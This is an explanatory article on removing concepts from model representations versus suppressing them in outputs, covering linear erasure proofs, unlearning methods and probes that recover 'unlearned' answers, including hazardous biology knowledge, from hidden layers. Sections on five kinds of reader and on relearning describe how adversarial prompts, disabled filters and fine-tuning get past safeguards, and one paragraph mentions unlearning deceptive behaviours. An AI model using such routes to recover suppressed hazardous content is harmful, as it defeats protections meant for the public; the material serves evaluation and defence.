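# Removing a concept from a model's representations rather than its outputs: guarantees and limits

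## Concepts, representations and who might read them

Concept erasure is a family of machine learning methods that edit a model's internal vectors so that nobody can use them to predict a chosen property of the input, such as the gender of the person a text describes. The usual alternative is output suppression, in which a developer trains the model or adds a filter so that it does not express the property, but places no requirement on the internal vectors. The difference matters because a company may share those vectors with customers, and later parts of the model compute with them.

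Another advantage of erasure is that it can come with a mathematical proof, which suppression mostly lacks. The proofs are narrower than the word "erasure" suggests. Most cover only readers that take weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, and only the data the developer used to fit the edit.

### From a biography to a vector to a guess

A dataset used throughout this literature illustrates how a network gets from text to an answer. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each biography is labelled with one of 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 people) to rapper (1,406), and a gender inferred from the pronouns. They concede that a binary gender label leaves out people who fit neither value. The task is to predict the occupation from everything after the first sentence.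 In their invented example, Nancy graduated from Lehigh University and has years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support, and the classifier should predict "nurse".

Their most elaborate classifier first replaces each word with a ready-made vector. A recurrent network then processes the sequence in both directions and gives each word a new vector that depends on its neighbours. These vectors are averaged, with larger weights on the more informative words, into a single vector for the whole biography. The last layer multiplies that vector by a matrix to get 28 scores and turns them into probabilities. Large language models have many more layers but work similarly. Each layer takes in the previous layer's vectors and puts out new ones, and the last layer converts them into an output. The vector at the chosen layer is called the representation, written X, and the labelled property,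 here gender, is called the concept, Z.

X encodes gender even though nobody intended it to, and this makes the predictions worse. The simplest classifier in the study, which uses only which words occur, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it identified correctly. Deleting first names and pronouns from the text does not remove all the information about gender. After deleting them, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, on a sample balanced so that random guessing would score 50%. The word-based classifier reached 65.5% and the recurrent network 68.2%. Words such as "husband" and "women" were still there, and so many words correlate with gender that deleting them all was not feasible. This is why there is interest in editing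 the vector instead of the text.

### What a probe can and cannot measure

A probe is a separate classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a model's representations, while the model itself stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies each number in X by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant. A nonlinear probe can do more, such as squaring the numbers or passing them through a small neural network. Suppose there are only four biographies, two of women and two of men, and the model represents each by a single number:

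| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 3 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Men | −1 and −3 | −2 and 2 |
| Average for women; for men | 2; −2 | 0; 0 |
| Covariance of X with gender (woman = 1, man = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual information between X and gender | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In case A, the linear rule "above zero means woman" is always right. In case B, the men sit on both sides of the women, so no single cut-off separates the two groups. Squaring the value does separate them, because it gives 0 for every woman and 4 for every man.

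Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together on average. When one of them is a yes-or-no label, calculating it only requires comparing averages. *LEACE* (2023), the paper behind a widely used linear eraser, writes it as the fraction of examples in a class multiplied by the gap between that class's average and the overall average. For the women in case A, this is ½ × (2 − 0) = 1. In case B the gap is zero, so the covariance is also zero.

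A loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction. It is convex if the penalty for a prediction halfway between two others is never more than the average of their two penalties. Squared error is convex. In case B, guessing 0.5 for everybody gives an average loss of 0.25, and a linear probe whose guess varies with X does worse. With a slope of 0.1, its average loss is 0.27. Counting mistakes is not a convex loss. The rule "man if X is above 1, otherwise woman" gets three of the four biographies in case B right, while a constant guess gets two. Linear guardedness, the property that the best-known erasure theorems guarantee, concerns convex losses, so it does not by itself limit accuracy to that of a constant guess.

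Mutual information is the amount that knowing X reduces uncertainty about Z, however X is used. It is zero only when the two are statistically independent. In both cases above it is one bit, because X always determines the gender. A probe gives an estimate of this quantity. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is there, but if it fails, a better probe might still succeed. A successful probe also needs to be compared with a control. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which researchers gave probes randomised labels that the probes could learn only by memorising. Nonlinear probes tended to do well on these too, so part of their accuracy on real labels may reflect their own capacity.

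### How removal began, and what it missed

The field began with word embeddings, which assign each word a vector learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Differences between vectors often correspond to relations between words. For example, "man" minus "woman" lies close to "king" minus "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-number vectors learned from Google News and found that the same arithmetic produced the pairing in their title. They also generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he", 29 of which were judged to be gender stereotypes by at least half of a ten-person panel.

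As a remedy, they took ten pairs of words such as she–he and mother–father, computed the difference within each pair, and found the one direction that accounted for most of the variation among those differences. They then subtracted the component along this direction from the vector of every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled what was left to unit length. A further step adjusted pairs such as grandmother and grandfather so that each neutral word lay equally far from both, a property they could prove. They also saw a limit to this guarantee, which they called indirect bias. "Receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football", neither of which is a gendered word, and by their measure the gender direction accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

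*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) measured how much gender bias remained after the edit. A clustering algorithm given no gender labels sorted the edited vectors of the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male-leaning and half female-leaning, into two groups. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, against 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the leaning of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25%. "Nurse" was no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours still included "receptionist" and "caregiver". The proof was correct, but it concerned distances to listed pairs of words, and most of the gender information lay elsewhere.

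This failure also occurs with linear classifiers. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) removed ten hand-picked gender directions from a different set of word vectors, and a linear classifier still identified the gender leaning of words 80.7% of the time. When it instead removed ten directions learned from labelled data, the figure fell to 54.4%. People are poor at guessing where a network stores a property. Later work therefore starts from labels, and the field still frames the problem this way. For example, *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) trains a classifier on the target concept to guide its edits and aims to preserve whatever else the representation encodes.

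### Two things called "concept"

A concept here is a property that varies from input to input, such as the gender of a biography's subject or the part of speech of a word in a sentence. Erasure theorems require a concept of this kind. *LEACE* starts with a vector X and a label Z that have a joint probability distribution, and everything it proves is about that pair.

In another literature, a "concept" is a body of knowledge or a kind of content, and removing it is often also called "concept erasure". Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, aim to remove what a model has learned about Harry Potter or guns. They distinguish this from removing attributes and biases, and acknowledge that defining a "concept" precisely is not trivial. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, target hazardous knowledge in biology,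 chemistry and computer security, and measure it with multiple-choice questions. For image generators, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, use a few words of text to specify the target, which may be nudity, an artist's style or a class of object. The methods in this literature mostly retrain or edit the weights, and for language models this is usually called unlearning.

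A theorem about erasing labels does not guarantee that knowledge is erased. One could label texts as "about virology" or "not about virology" and erase that label. No linear probe under a convex loss could then use X to tell which texts concern virology. But all the virology texts share one value of the label, so erasing it need not disturb anything that distinguishes one virus from another, or a right answer from a wrong one, and a dangerous answer depends on those distinctions. Conversely, a model might lose every fact in the field while its vectors still indicate the topic. Li and colleagues note that nobody had shown in earlier work that methods for erasing broader concepts such as gender also eliminate scientific knowledge.

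A further obstacle is that a theorem about X and Z concerns averages over a given population of inputs, whereas a person who wants forbidden content chooses the wording. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) contrasts objects such as a cassette player, which people can describe in only a few ways, with nudity, which a prompt can evoke without naming it.

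Researchers also test the removal of a label by checking whether a probe beats the best constant guess, but they test the removal of knowledge by asking the model questions, and the result can depend on how they ask. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) tested several unlearning methods on 18 topics. After one of them, a small Gemma model seemed to have lost almost all its knowledge of the removed topics when it answered in its own words, getting 7.3% of questions right. When it chose from four options, it got 43.4% right, where chance is 25%.

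### Five readers

A claim that a concept has been removed means little unless we know who is trying to read it and how. Five kinds of reader cover most cases.

An ordinary user types requests and sees outputs. Suppressing the output may be enough to keep a children's chatbot from talking about guns, if the children do not try to get around its restrictions.

A different kind of reader trains a probe on shared vectors. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a data distributor that passes representations to customers and wants to keep private the gender or race of the people behind the data. A customer may never see the model's outputs, but with some labelled examples can train any probe and has no reason to use only a linear one.

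A prompt searcher tries many prompts through the model's ordinary interface. *TEA* (2026), a method for removing content from image generators, considers two versions of this reader. One writes prompts without any knowledge of the model's internals, and the other has the model's weights and uses them to compute better prompts. Neither changes the weights, and *TEA* explicitly excludes attackers who do.

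Someone who holds the weights can do all of the above and can also retrain the model. A filter offers little protection against them. Gandikota and colleagues note that the first public version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, came with a filter that users could easily disable because they had the code. Users may also retrain the model without trying to recover the erased concept. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) examines whether erased image concepts come back after a user fine-tunes the model on four pictures of a dog, a subject unrelated to what the developer removed.

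The last reader is the model's own later layers. They have no aims, but they compute with X, and the problem in a hiring tool is that they use gender. Ravfogel and colleagues split a classifier into an encoder and a final linear layer and place the eraser between the two, so only a linear computation remains before the occupation scores, and a linear guarantee suits it. If the developer places the eraser earlier in the model, the layers that follow are nonlinear, and a layer that squares its input would recover gender in case B. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, notes that a cue can become almost unreadable to a linear probe and still affect the decision. Its traces may be nonlinear, may sit in other units, or may already have entered later computation. Conversely, Belinkov points out that a probe can find a property in X that the model never uses.

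## Suppressing a concept in a model's outputs

Developers who want a model to avoid a subject usually constrain only its outputs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this suppression from removal, which means training a new model on data without the unwanted examples, or using a shortcut with provably similar results. Suppression makes unwanted output less likely but does not guarantee that the model could never produce it. Removal does not guarantee this either, because a model trained on no copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still generate one by combining other things in its data.

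### What each method promises

Refusal training rewards a model for declining certain requests. Li and colleagues describe it as the primary safeguard against malicious use, but say that adversarial prompts can bypass it. A filter leaves the model unchanged and adds a check around it, often a second model that blocks suspect requests or responses. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter for Spiderman needs information about Spiderman, so the system as a whole still contains that information.

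Unlearning losses change the model's weights using two sets of texts: a forget set with the unwanted material and a retain set with material to preserve. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, reverses ordinary training on the forget set, which lowers the probability p of each listed answer, and trains normally on the retain set. Since log p has no lower limit, the forget term can keep pulling on the weights long after the answer has become improbable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It compares p with p₀, the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the same answer, and minimises

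−(2/β) log σ(−β log(p/p₀)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β is a positive constant. The push on the weights is then the one from GradDiff's forget term, multiplied by 2p^β/(p^β + p₀^β). This factor starts at 1. With β = 1, it has dropped to 0.2 by the time the answer is a ninth as likely as it was. SimNPO does without the frozen copy and uses the average log-probability per token, so that the length of an answer matters less.

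Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the model's hidden vectors instead of its outputs. The developer picks a random direction u and a constant c, then trains the model so that, at one intermediate layer, the vectors for forget-set text move close to c·u and those for retain-set text stay close to their original values.

| Method | What success means | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
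| Refusal training | The model declines | Requests similar to those in training |
| Filter | The user does not receive flagged text | Whatever passes through the filter |
| GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO | The listed answers become improbable | Prompts in the forget set |
| RMU | Vectors at one layer land near a single point | Texts in the forget set |

All of these are training or design goals, not theorems, so any effect on a reworded prompt depends on how well the training generalises. Only RMU directly constrains the representation, and it comes with no proof about what information remains there. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) comes closest to a proof. It shows that RMU's forget loss, if applied at the final layer, puts an upper bound on the statistical dependence between the vectors and the next token in a batch of forget-set text. If that loss were exactly zero, every vector would be the same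 and would carry no information. But RMU normally acts on an earlier layer, and when the loss is small but not zero, the vectors may still carry a lot of information. Suppose training brings every vector to within 0.01 of the target, with the vectors for "yes" questions on one side and those for "no" questions on the other. The squared distance is at most 0.0001, yet a linear probe can still separate the two groups perfectly.

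### How a model can store an answer without showing it

The last layer of a language model multiplies the representation by a matrix W to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change.

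Take a model with only two tokens, "yes" and "no", and a representation of two numbers, h1 and h2. Let the logits be h1 + h2 for "yes" and −h1 + h2 for "no". The probability of "yes" is then 1/(1 + e^(−2·h1)), in which h2 does not appear. Suppose that both numbers originally depend on the right answer, and that suppression sets h1 to zero:

| | Right answer | (h1, h2) | Logits | Probability of "yes" |
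|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | yes | (2, 3) | 5 and 1 | 98% |
| Before | no | (−2, −3) | −5 and −1 | 2% |
| After | yes | (0, 3) | 3 and 3 | 50% |
| After | no | (0, −3) | −3 and −3 | 50% |

After suppression, the output is a coin toss for every question, however it is worded, as long as h1 stays at zero. But a probe that checks the sign of h2 is right every time, and anyone with the weights could also replace the last layer with one that uses h2.

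Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove a general version of this for classifiers. They take a model retrained without the forget set and add a fixed vector, which the last layer maps to zero, to its representation of every forget-set input. The outputs stay identical to those of the retrained model, but a linear projection can reveal the difference in the representations. Image classifiers have many such vectors. The last layer of the ResNet-18 they use turns 512 numbers into ten scores, so at least 502 independent directions have no effect on the output. A language model's vocabulary is usually larger than the dimension of its representation vectors. LLaMA-2-7B has 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so there may be no direction that leaves the output exactly unchanged.

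Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore allow for directions that change the output slightly. They call a direction v of length one ε-insensitive if a unit step along it changes every logit by the same amount, give or take ε. In the yes-or-no model, the h2 direction has ε = 0 and the h1 direction has ε = 1. In their theorem, S is the meaning of the correct response, C is the prompt with any text generated so far, R is the representation, and Z is the token the model puts out, not a concept. They split the representation as

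R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ.

Here r₀ is the average representation, μ_S is the average position along v for inputs whose answer is S, ζ is the remaining variation along v, and ξ is everything at right angles to v. They assume that ζ follows a normal distribution with variance τ², and that ζ and ξ are jointly independent of the prompt and the answer. Theorem 1 then gives two bounds:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

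I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

I is mutual information, and N is entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal distribution. If μ_S is normal with variance 15 and τ² is 1, the representation carries at least two bits of information about the answer. If ε is also zero, the output carries no information about the answer given the prompt.

The lower bound follows from projecting R onto v, which leaves μ_S + ζ, and applying a standard inequality for the entropy of a sum of independent variables. The upper bound holds because switching from one answer to another changes the logits by at most ε times the change in μ_S, apart from a shift common to all logits. This limits how much the token probabilities can change. The lower bound depends on the layers before the last one and the upper bound depends on W, so the lower bound can be high and the upper bound low in the same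 model.

The theorem's premises are hard to satisfy. If S has finitely many values, so does μ_S, and its entropy power is zero. The theorem then guarantees only that the representation holds at least zero bits, even in the yes-or-no model, where the representation holds one bit. The noise assumption is also hard to satisfy. In the setup before the theorem, R is a fixed function of C, as it is in an ordinary language model. The prompt and the answer then determine ζ, so it cannot vary independently of them.

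The most serious weakness is that the bound on the output conditions on the prompt while the bound on the representation does not. If each question in a dataset has one answer, a representation that identifies the question also identifies the answer for anyone who has the list of answers. I(S; R) would therefore be high even for a model that had never seen the facts. The gap disappears if we condition on the prompt in both places, because R is a function of C and adds no information about S beyond what C already gives, and neither does Z. This is true of both the original model, which answers correctly, and the unlearned one. Part of the separation in the theorem therefore comes from measuring information in two different ways. The algebra of the yes-or-no model still holds because it doesn't depend on these premises, but it shows only that a model could hide an answer in this way.

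### Training a new decoder on each layer

To test whether existing methods leave answers behind, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder on each layer of models that had gone through unlearning. Each decoder has the same form as the model's last layer and starts from that layer's weights. It receives the vectors its layer computes for a question and the answer so far, and learns to predict the answer's next token. They kept the model frozen, trained the decoders on 80% of the forget set, and tested them on the other 20%.

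Their first benchmark, TOFU, consists of questions and answers about invented authors. A LLaMA-3.2-1B model had learned this material through fine-tuning. The forget set contains the 400 questions about 20 of these authors. They applied the unlearning methods NPO, SimNPO and RMU, and used a separate model to judge whether each generated answer implied the true one. For almost every method, the decoders on hidden layers produced more correct answers than the model did.

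The second, MUSE-News, tests whether LLaMA-2-7B can continue 100 news articles word for word and answer 100 questions about the news. Here they tested GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and two methods meant to make unlearning harder to undo, SURE and SAM. After NPO, SURE or SAM, the model itself reproduced almost none of the articles' text, but the decoders recovered much of it from several layers. For every method, decoders on the final layers did better on the factual questions than the model's output. For example, when asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the model answered 2004 after NPO, while a decoder on layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

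The multiple-choice questions in WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the hazardous-knowledge benchmark by Li and colleagues, were rewritten as open-ended questions, and a language model graded Zephyr-7B's answers. After unlearning with GradDiff, NPO or SimNPO, the model's answers scored close to zero, but the decoders again found substantial hazardous content in its hidden layers.

RMU is the most interesting case because it did well on other tests, yet Reisizadeh and colleagues' decoders recovered more from it than from SimNPO or NPO. Li and colleagues had earlier tested a forerunner of RMU that pushed the vectors from "expert" towards "novice" instead of in a random direction. They trained linear probes on half of the questions to choose among the four options, and on the other half the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They concluded that the method does more than hide the information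 superficially. Reisizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that RMU does well under linear probing. It also had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods they compare, at 31.2% against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO.

Their explanation is that a model can fail every multiple-choice question if it misranks a few candidate tokens at one position, even though the rest of the answer is still readable. The new decoder has far more outputs than a four-way probe and uses the vectors for a whole answer instead of one choice, but both are linear at each position. For Zephyr-7B, the probe has about 16,000 weights and a decoder over the full vocabulary has about 131 million.

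### Is the probe reading the answer or learning it?

A decoder that large can also learn facts from its own training data. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so a random split puts about 16 of them in the training portion. If some of the training answers reveal that an author writes fantasy novels, the decoder may correctly answer a held-out question about the author's genre even if the model retains nothing. Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report holding out whole authors or training the decoders on a model that never learned the forget set.

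Such a control would distinguish the two explanations. If a decoder answered 20% of the held-out questions from a model that had never seen the authors, and 35% from the unlearned one, the extra 15 points would be evidence of retained knowledge. If it answered 35% from both, the result would not show whether unlearning had left any knowledge behind. For most subjects this control is very expensive, because it means training a model from scratch on data that provably excludes the subject, as Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Ignorance*. They also tested ten models on questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, and all ten scored 0%. A suitable control for TOFU therefore only requires fine-tuning the same starting model on the other authors.

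Yong and colleagues ran this comparison for image classifiers. They trained ResNet-18 on ten classes, applied various methods to make it forget one, and then trained a linear probe on its representations of pictures from all ten. The probe recognised that class 98.2% of the time in the original model. In a model retrained without the class, the probe still reached 45.1%, compared with about 10% for guessing, because it had been trained on pictures of the class and could use the model's general visual features. The retrained model itself never named the class in its output. Three of the forgetting methods, SCRUB, SSD and POUR-P, also reduced the model's own accuracy on the class to zero. Probe accuracy after SCRUB was 46.0%, close to the retrained model's, but it was 25 percentage points above that baseline after SSD and 38 above it after POUR-P. Even SCRUB's result does not amount to removal,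 because its representations were still well outside the range found among retrained models on a separate measure of similarity.

The evidence for language models is less direct. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) compares probe accuracy with a null baseline and finds that gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and training the model to say "I don't know" all change the output but leave a detectable signature of memorised text. Without training a probe on answers, Peleg and colleagues subtract the vector for a question without its identifying names from the vector for the original question, then measure whether these differences point the same way across many questions. In all ten models, the differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter questions but not for TOFU questions. However, the Harry Potter questions share one fictional world, while 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors,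 so some of the spread may come from the variety of subjects rather than a lack of knowledge.

Probe results can be hard to interpret whether the probe succeeds or fails. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports that a linear probe distinguished two contrasting kinds of prompt with 99% accuracy before unlearning and 93–99% after. The prompts themselves differ, so this does not show that the unwanted behaviour survives. A probe for the behaviour, which tried to predict when the original model would give in, was barely better than chance even before unlearning, so its failure afterwards could not have shown that the behaviour had been removed.

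### Training the model against its probes

If a new decoder can recover an answer, one remedy is to train the model against such decoders. Reisizadeh and colleagues' version, probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS), attaches decoders to four layers and trains them to predict the forget-set text. The model then trains on the usual forget and retain losses, in this case NPO's, plus a reward for making the decoders' predictions worse. PARS adds about two hours of training on each benchmark and uses 15–50% more memory.

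They also tested what happens when somebody fine-tunes the edited model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. Lower scores mean better forgetting, and each pair gives the score before and after this relearning:

| | TOFU: correct answers | MUSE-News: verbatim text | MUSE-News: facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| GradDiff | 22.4 → 31.9 | 22.5 → 73.2 | 53.4 → 57.1 |
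| NPO | 18.6 → 20.4 | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 → 22.4 | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 |
| RMU | 17.4 → 26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| SURE | not tested | 0.0 → 39.5 | 38.7 → 49.5 |
| SAM | not tested | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 |
| PARS | 13.0 → 20.4 | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

PARS helps mainly against relearning on MUSE-News. After relearning, its verbatim recall is 26.8, about 35% lower than SAM's 41.3, and its factual recall is 45.3, about 10% lower than SAM's 50.1. The paper's text gives these reductions as 61% and 19% and describes forgetting on TOFU as perfect, but none of these claims matches its own results. On TOFU, PARS is level with NPO after relearning. PARS does not appear to reduce usefulness much, since it scores 34.7 on retained TOFU questions, compared with 30.9 for the original model.

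Some of what the relearning test measures must be new learning, because after 75 steps the GradDiff and SimNPO models reproduce more of the news text than the original model did. When the researchers allowed 64 attempts at each TOFU question, PARS scored 73.7 and the original model 84.3, so most of the suppressed answers still appeared in the outputs. But RMU scored 96.7, well above the original, which suggests that 64 attempts also reward lucky guesses. A model that had never seen the TOFU authors would again be the right comparison.

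PARS comes with no proof. It trains against one kind of decoder on four chosen layers and on the forget set only, so a different probe, or the same probe on another layer, might still succeed.

### A network small enough to check

Nobody knows exactly what a language model stores, or where, which is a difficulty for all these experiments. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a network simple enough to trace every feature. Its encoder compresses 16 input numbers into four, and its decoder reconstructs the 16 from those. Each input is a feature that is present a tenth of the time. In the main experiments, features A and B point in opposite directions along the same axis of the four-number representation. The researchers then penalised any output for B while continuing to train the network to reconstruct the inputs.

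Detection of B is measured by the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. With the encoder frozen, suppression lowered this probability at the output to 0.505. Resetting a single number, the constant that the decoder adds before it sets negative values to zero, raised it to 0.815. The information was still there because freezing the encoder preserves the representation by design, but the experiment also shows how small a change could bring much of it back to the output. However, at a threshold with about 1% false alarms, the restored output caught only 35.5% of the inputs containing B.

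They also tried replacing B's score before the cut-off with its absolute value. This also increased the output for B, but more so on inputs containing only A, and the detection score was 0.159. Testing only on inputs containing B would have made this look like a recovery.

Fitted LEACE, the linear eraser, reduced detection to 0.502, about as low as suppression did. It also roughly doubled the error in reconstructing A, because the two features share an axis. Suppression left A's error unchanged.

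When the encoder could change as well, resetting the constant no longer helped, and a linear probe's score for B on the representation fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A nonlinear probe built from decision trees still scored 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. The remaining trace of B was faint enough that adding a little random noise to the representation reduced this probe to chance.

The penalty on B was not needed to shrink B's contribution to the representation. Starting from the models with suppressed outputs, the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs, and B's contribution fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated this with B always absent from the inputs, the contribution stayed at 0.2. In this network B is independent of the other features, so it cannot help predict them and only interferes. Samanta and colleagues prove, for a simplified case where the rest of the network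 stays fixed, that this interference adds to the reconstruction error and that training shrinks the part of B's contribution that causes it.

This suggests that the retain set in ordinary unlearning might cause some of the erasure. But Samanta and colleagues say their study does not establish that unlearning in language models follows the same dynamics. They also note that if B were correlated with the other features, training could reward the network for keeping part of it, and subjects in real text are rarely independent.

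## Linear guardedness and why equal class means secure it

Unlike the suppression methods, linear erasure comes with a proof about the representation itself. If the average representation is the same for every value of the concept, which is easy to check, no linear predictor of the concept can beat a constant guess under any convex loss.

Four equally likely inputs are enough to follow the whole argument. The model represents each of them by two numbers:

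| Input | Z | X | X after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| B | 0 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| C | 1 | (1, −3) | (0, −3) |
| D | 1 | (1, 3) | (0, 3) |

The eraser here sets the first number to zero. Before erasure, the average of X is (−1, 0) for Z = 0 and (1, 0) for Z = 1, and a linear rule that checks the sign of the first number always predicts Z correctly. We calculate the covariance with Z from the averages, as in case A. It is ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5 for the first number and ½ × (0 − 0) = 0 for the second, so Cov(X, Z) = (0.5, 0). After erasure, both class averages are (0, 0), and so is the covariance.

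### What it means to guard a concept

Guardedness is always relative to a family of predictors and a way of scoring them. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines it using log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gives to the right answer. The definition compares the lowest average loss that a constant guess can reach with the lowest that any predictor in the family can reach by using X. X is ε-guarded if the second is lower than the first by less than ε. If the family contained every possible predictor, this difference would be the mutual information between X and Z. With a smaller family, it counts only the information that the family can use.

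*LEACE* extends the definition to other losses. Write η(x) for the prediction and L(η, z) for the penalty when the right answer is z. The lowest loss available to a constant guess b, called the trivially attainable loss, is

L₀ = inf over b of E[L(b, Z)].

A representation guards Z if no other representation would leave the family's best predictor of Z with a higher loss. This happens exactly when the best loss is L₀. The family includes all constant guesses, so the best loss can't exceed L₀ for any representation. A representation that is always zero reaches this maximum because it turns every predictor into a constant guess.

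Linear guardedness is the case where the family contains all predictors of the form η(x) = Wx + b, and the losses are all non-negative losses convex in η. Logistic regression passes its score through a sigmoid to get a probability, but it counts as linear here because the sigmoid is treated as part of the loss, and log loss is convex in the score.

### Five statements of one condition

*LEACE* proves that the following are equivalent:

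1. X linearly guards Z.
2. For every convex loss, no linear predictor gets below the trivially attainable loss.
3. The average of X is the same in every class, so E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for each class i.
4. Every number in X has zero covariance with every number in Z.
5. Every linear predictor has the same average output in every class. The paper calls this statistical parity.

If there are more than two classes, Z is a list with a 1 in the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. For the 28 occupations in the biographies dataset, Z would have 28 entries.

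Statements 1 and 2 are equivalent by the argument about L₀ above. Statements 3 and 4 are equivalent because each covariance is the gap between a class average and the overall average, multiplied by the class's probability, which is never zero. Statement 3 implies statement 5 because the average of WX + b is W times the average of X, plus b. Conversely, the function that returns X unchanged is linear, so applying statement 5 to it shows that the class averages are equal. The remaining step is to connect statement 2, about losses, to statement 3, about averages.

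### Why equal means are enough

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average input. Let η(x) = Wx + b be any linear predictor and L any convex loss, and suppose that the class averages are equal.

1. E[L(η(X), Z)] = E[ E[L(η(X), Z) | Z] ]. Averaging within each class and then across classes gives the overall average.
2. This is at least E[ L(E[η(X) | Z], Z) ]. Within a class the right answer is fixed, so by Jensen's inequality, replacing the predictions with their class average cannot raise the loss.
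3. This equals E[ L(W·E[X | Z] + b, Z) ]. For a linear predictor, the average prediction is the prediction at the average.
4. This equals E[ L(W·E[X] + b, Z) ], because the class averages all equal the overall average.
5. This is at least L₀, because W·E[X] + b no longer depends on the input and is therefore a constant guess.

For example, suppose we score the predictor η = 0.5 + 0.1·x₂ on the erased points with squared error, where x₂ is the second number. For Z = 0, it predicts 0.4 and 0.6, with losses of 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.26. For Z = 1, it predicts 0.2 and 0.8, with losses of 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. Its overall loss is 0.30. The predictions average 0.5 in both classes, and guessing 0.5 every time would give a loss of only 0.25. With a slope of w instead of 0.1, the loss is 0.25 + 5w², so any nonzero slope increases it.

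The proof uses each assumption in only one step. Step 2 fails without convexity. Step 3 fails for a predictor that squares its input, because the average of the squares is generally not the square of the average. Only step 4 needs the class means to be equal.

### Why nothing less is enough

For the converse, suppose a constant guess is optimal for every convex loss. Then it is optimal for log loss, which is enough to imply that the class averages are equal. Some other convex losses would not be enough. For example, a loss that assigns the same penalty to every prediction is convex, but a constant guess is optimal under it for any data.

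With two classes, let p be the probability that Z = 1, and let the predictor give Z = 1 the probability σ(w·x + b), where σ is the sigmoid. The best constant guess is p, which corresponds to w = 0 and σ(b) = p. At that point, the gradient of the average log loss with respect to w is

E[(p − Z)X] = −Cov(X, Z).

If this were not zero, a small step in the opposite direction would lower the loss, and the constant guess would not be optimal. So the covariance must be zero, which makes the class averages equal. For several classes, *LEACE* similarly sets the derivatives for each class's weights and constant to zero.

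On the original four points, the gradient is (−0.5, 0), so a small positive weight on the first number should lower the loss. A weight of 0.1 lowers it from 0.693, the loss from predicting 50% for every point, to 0.644.

A blog post by EleutherAI, a research group that helped develop *LEACE*, gives a sharper result for two classes and convex losses that never increase as the score moves towards the right answer. Let δ be the average of X for Z = 1 minus the average for Z = 0. A linear predictor with weights β can beat the constant guess only if β·δ is positive. If β·δ is positive, some rescaled and shifted version of the predictor beats that guess.

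So even a tiny gap between the averages lets a linear predictor do better than guessing. On the original points, the gap δ is (2, 0). The weights (0.1, 1) rely almost entirely on the second number, which is useless to a linear predictor, but their product with δ is 0.2. Multiplying their score by 0.04 gives a log loss of 0.6921, just below the 0.6931 of a coin toss. An eraser that shrinks the gap without closing it reduces the predictor's advantage but does not achieve linear guardedness.

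### What an affine eraser has to do

An affine eraser multiplies the representation by a matrix P and adds a constant vector b. The constant has no effect on covariance, so

Cov(PX + b, Z) = P·Cov(X, Z).

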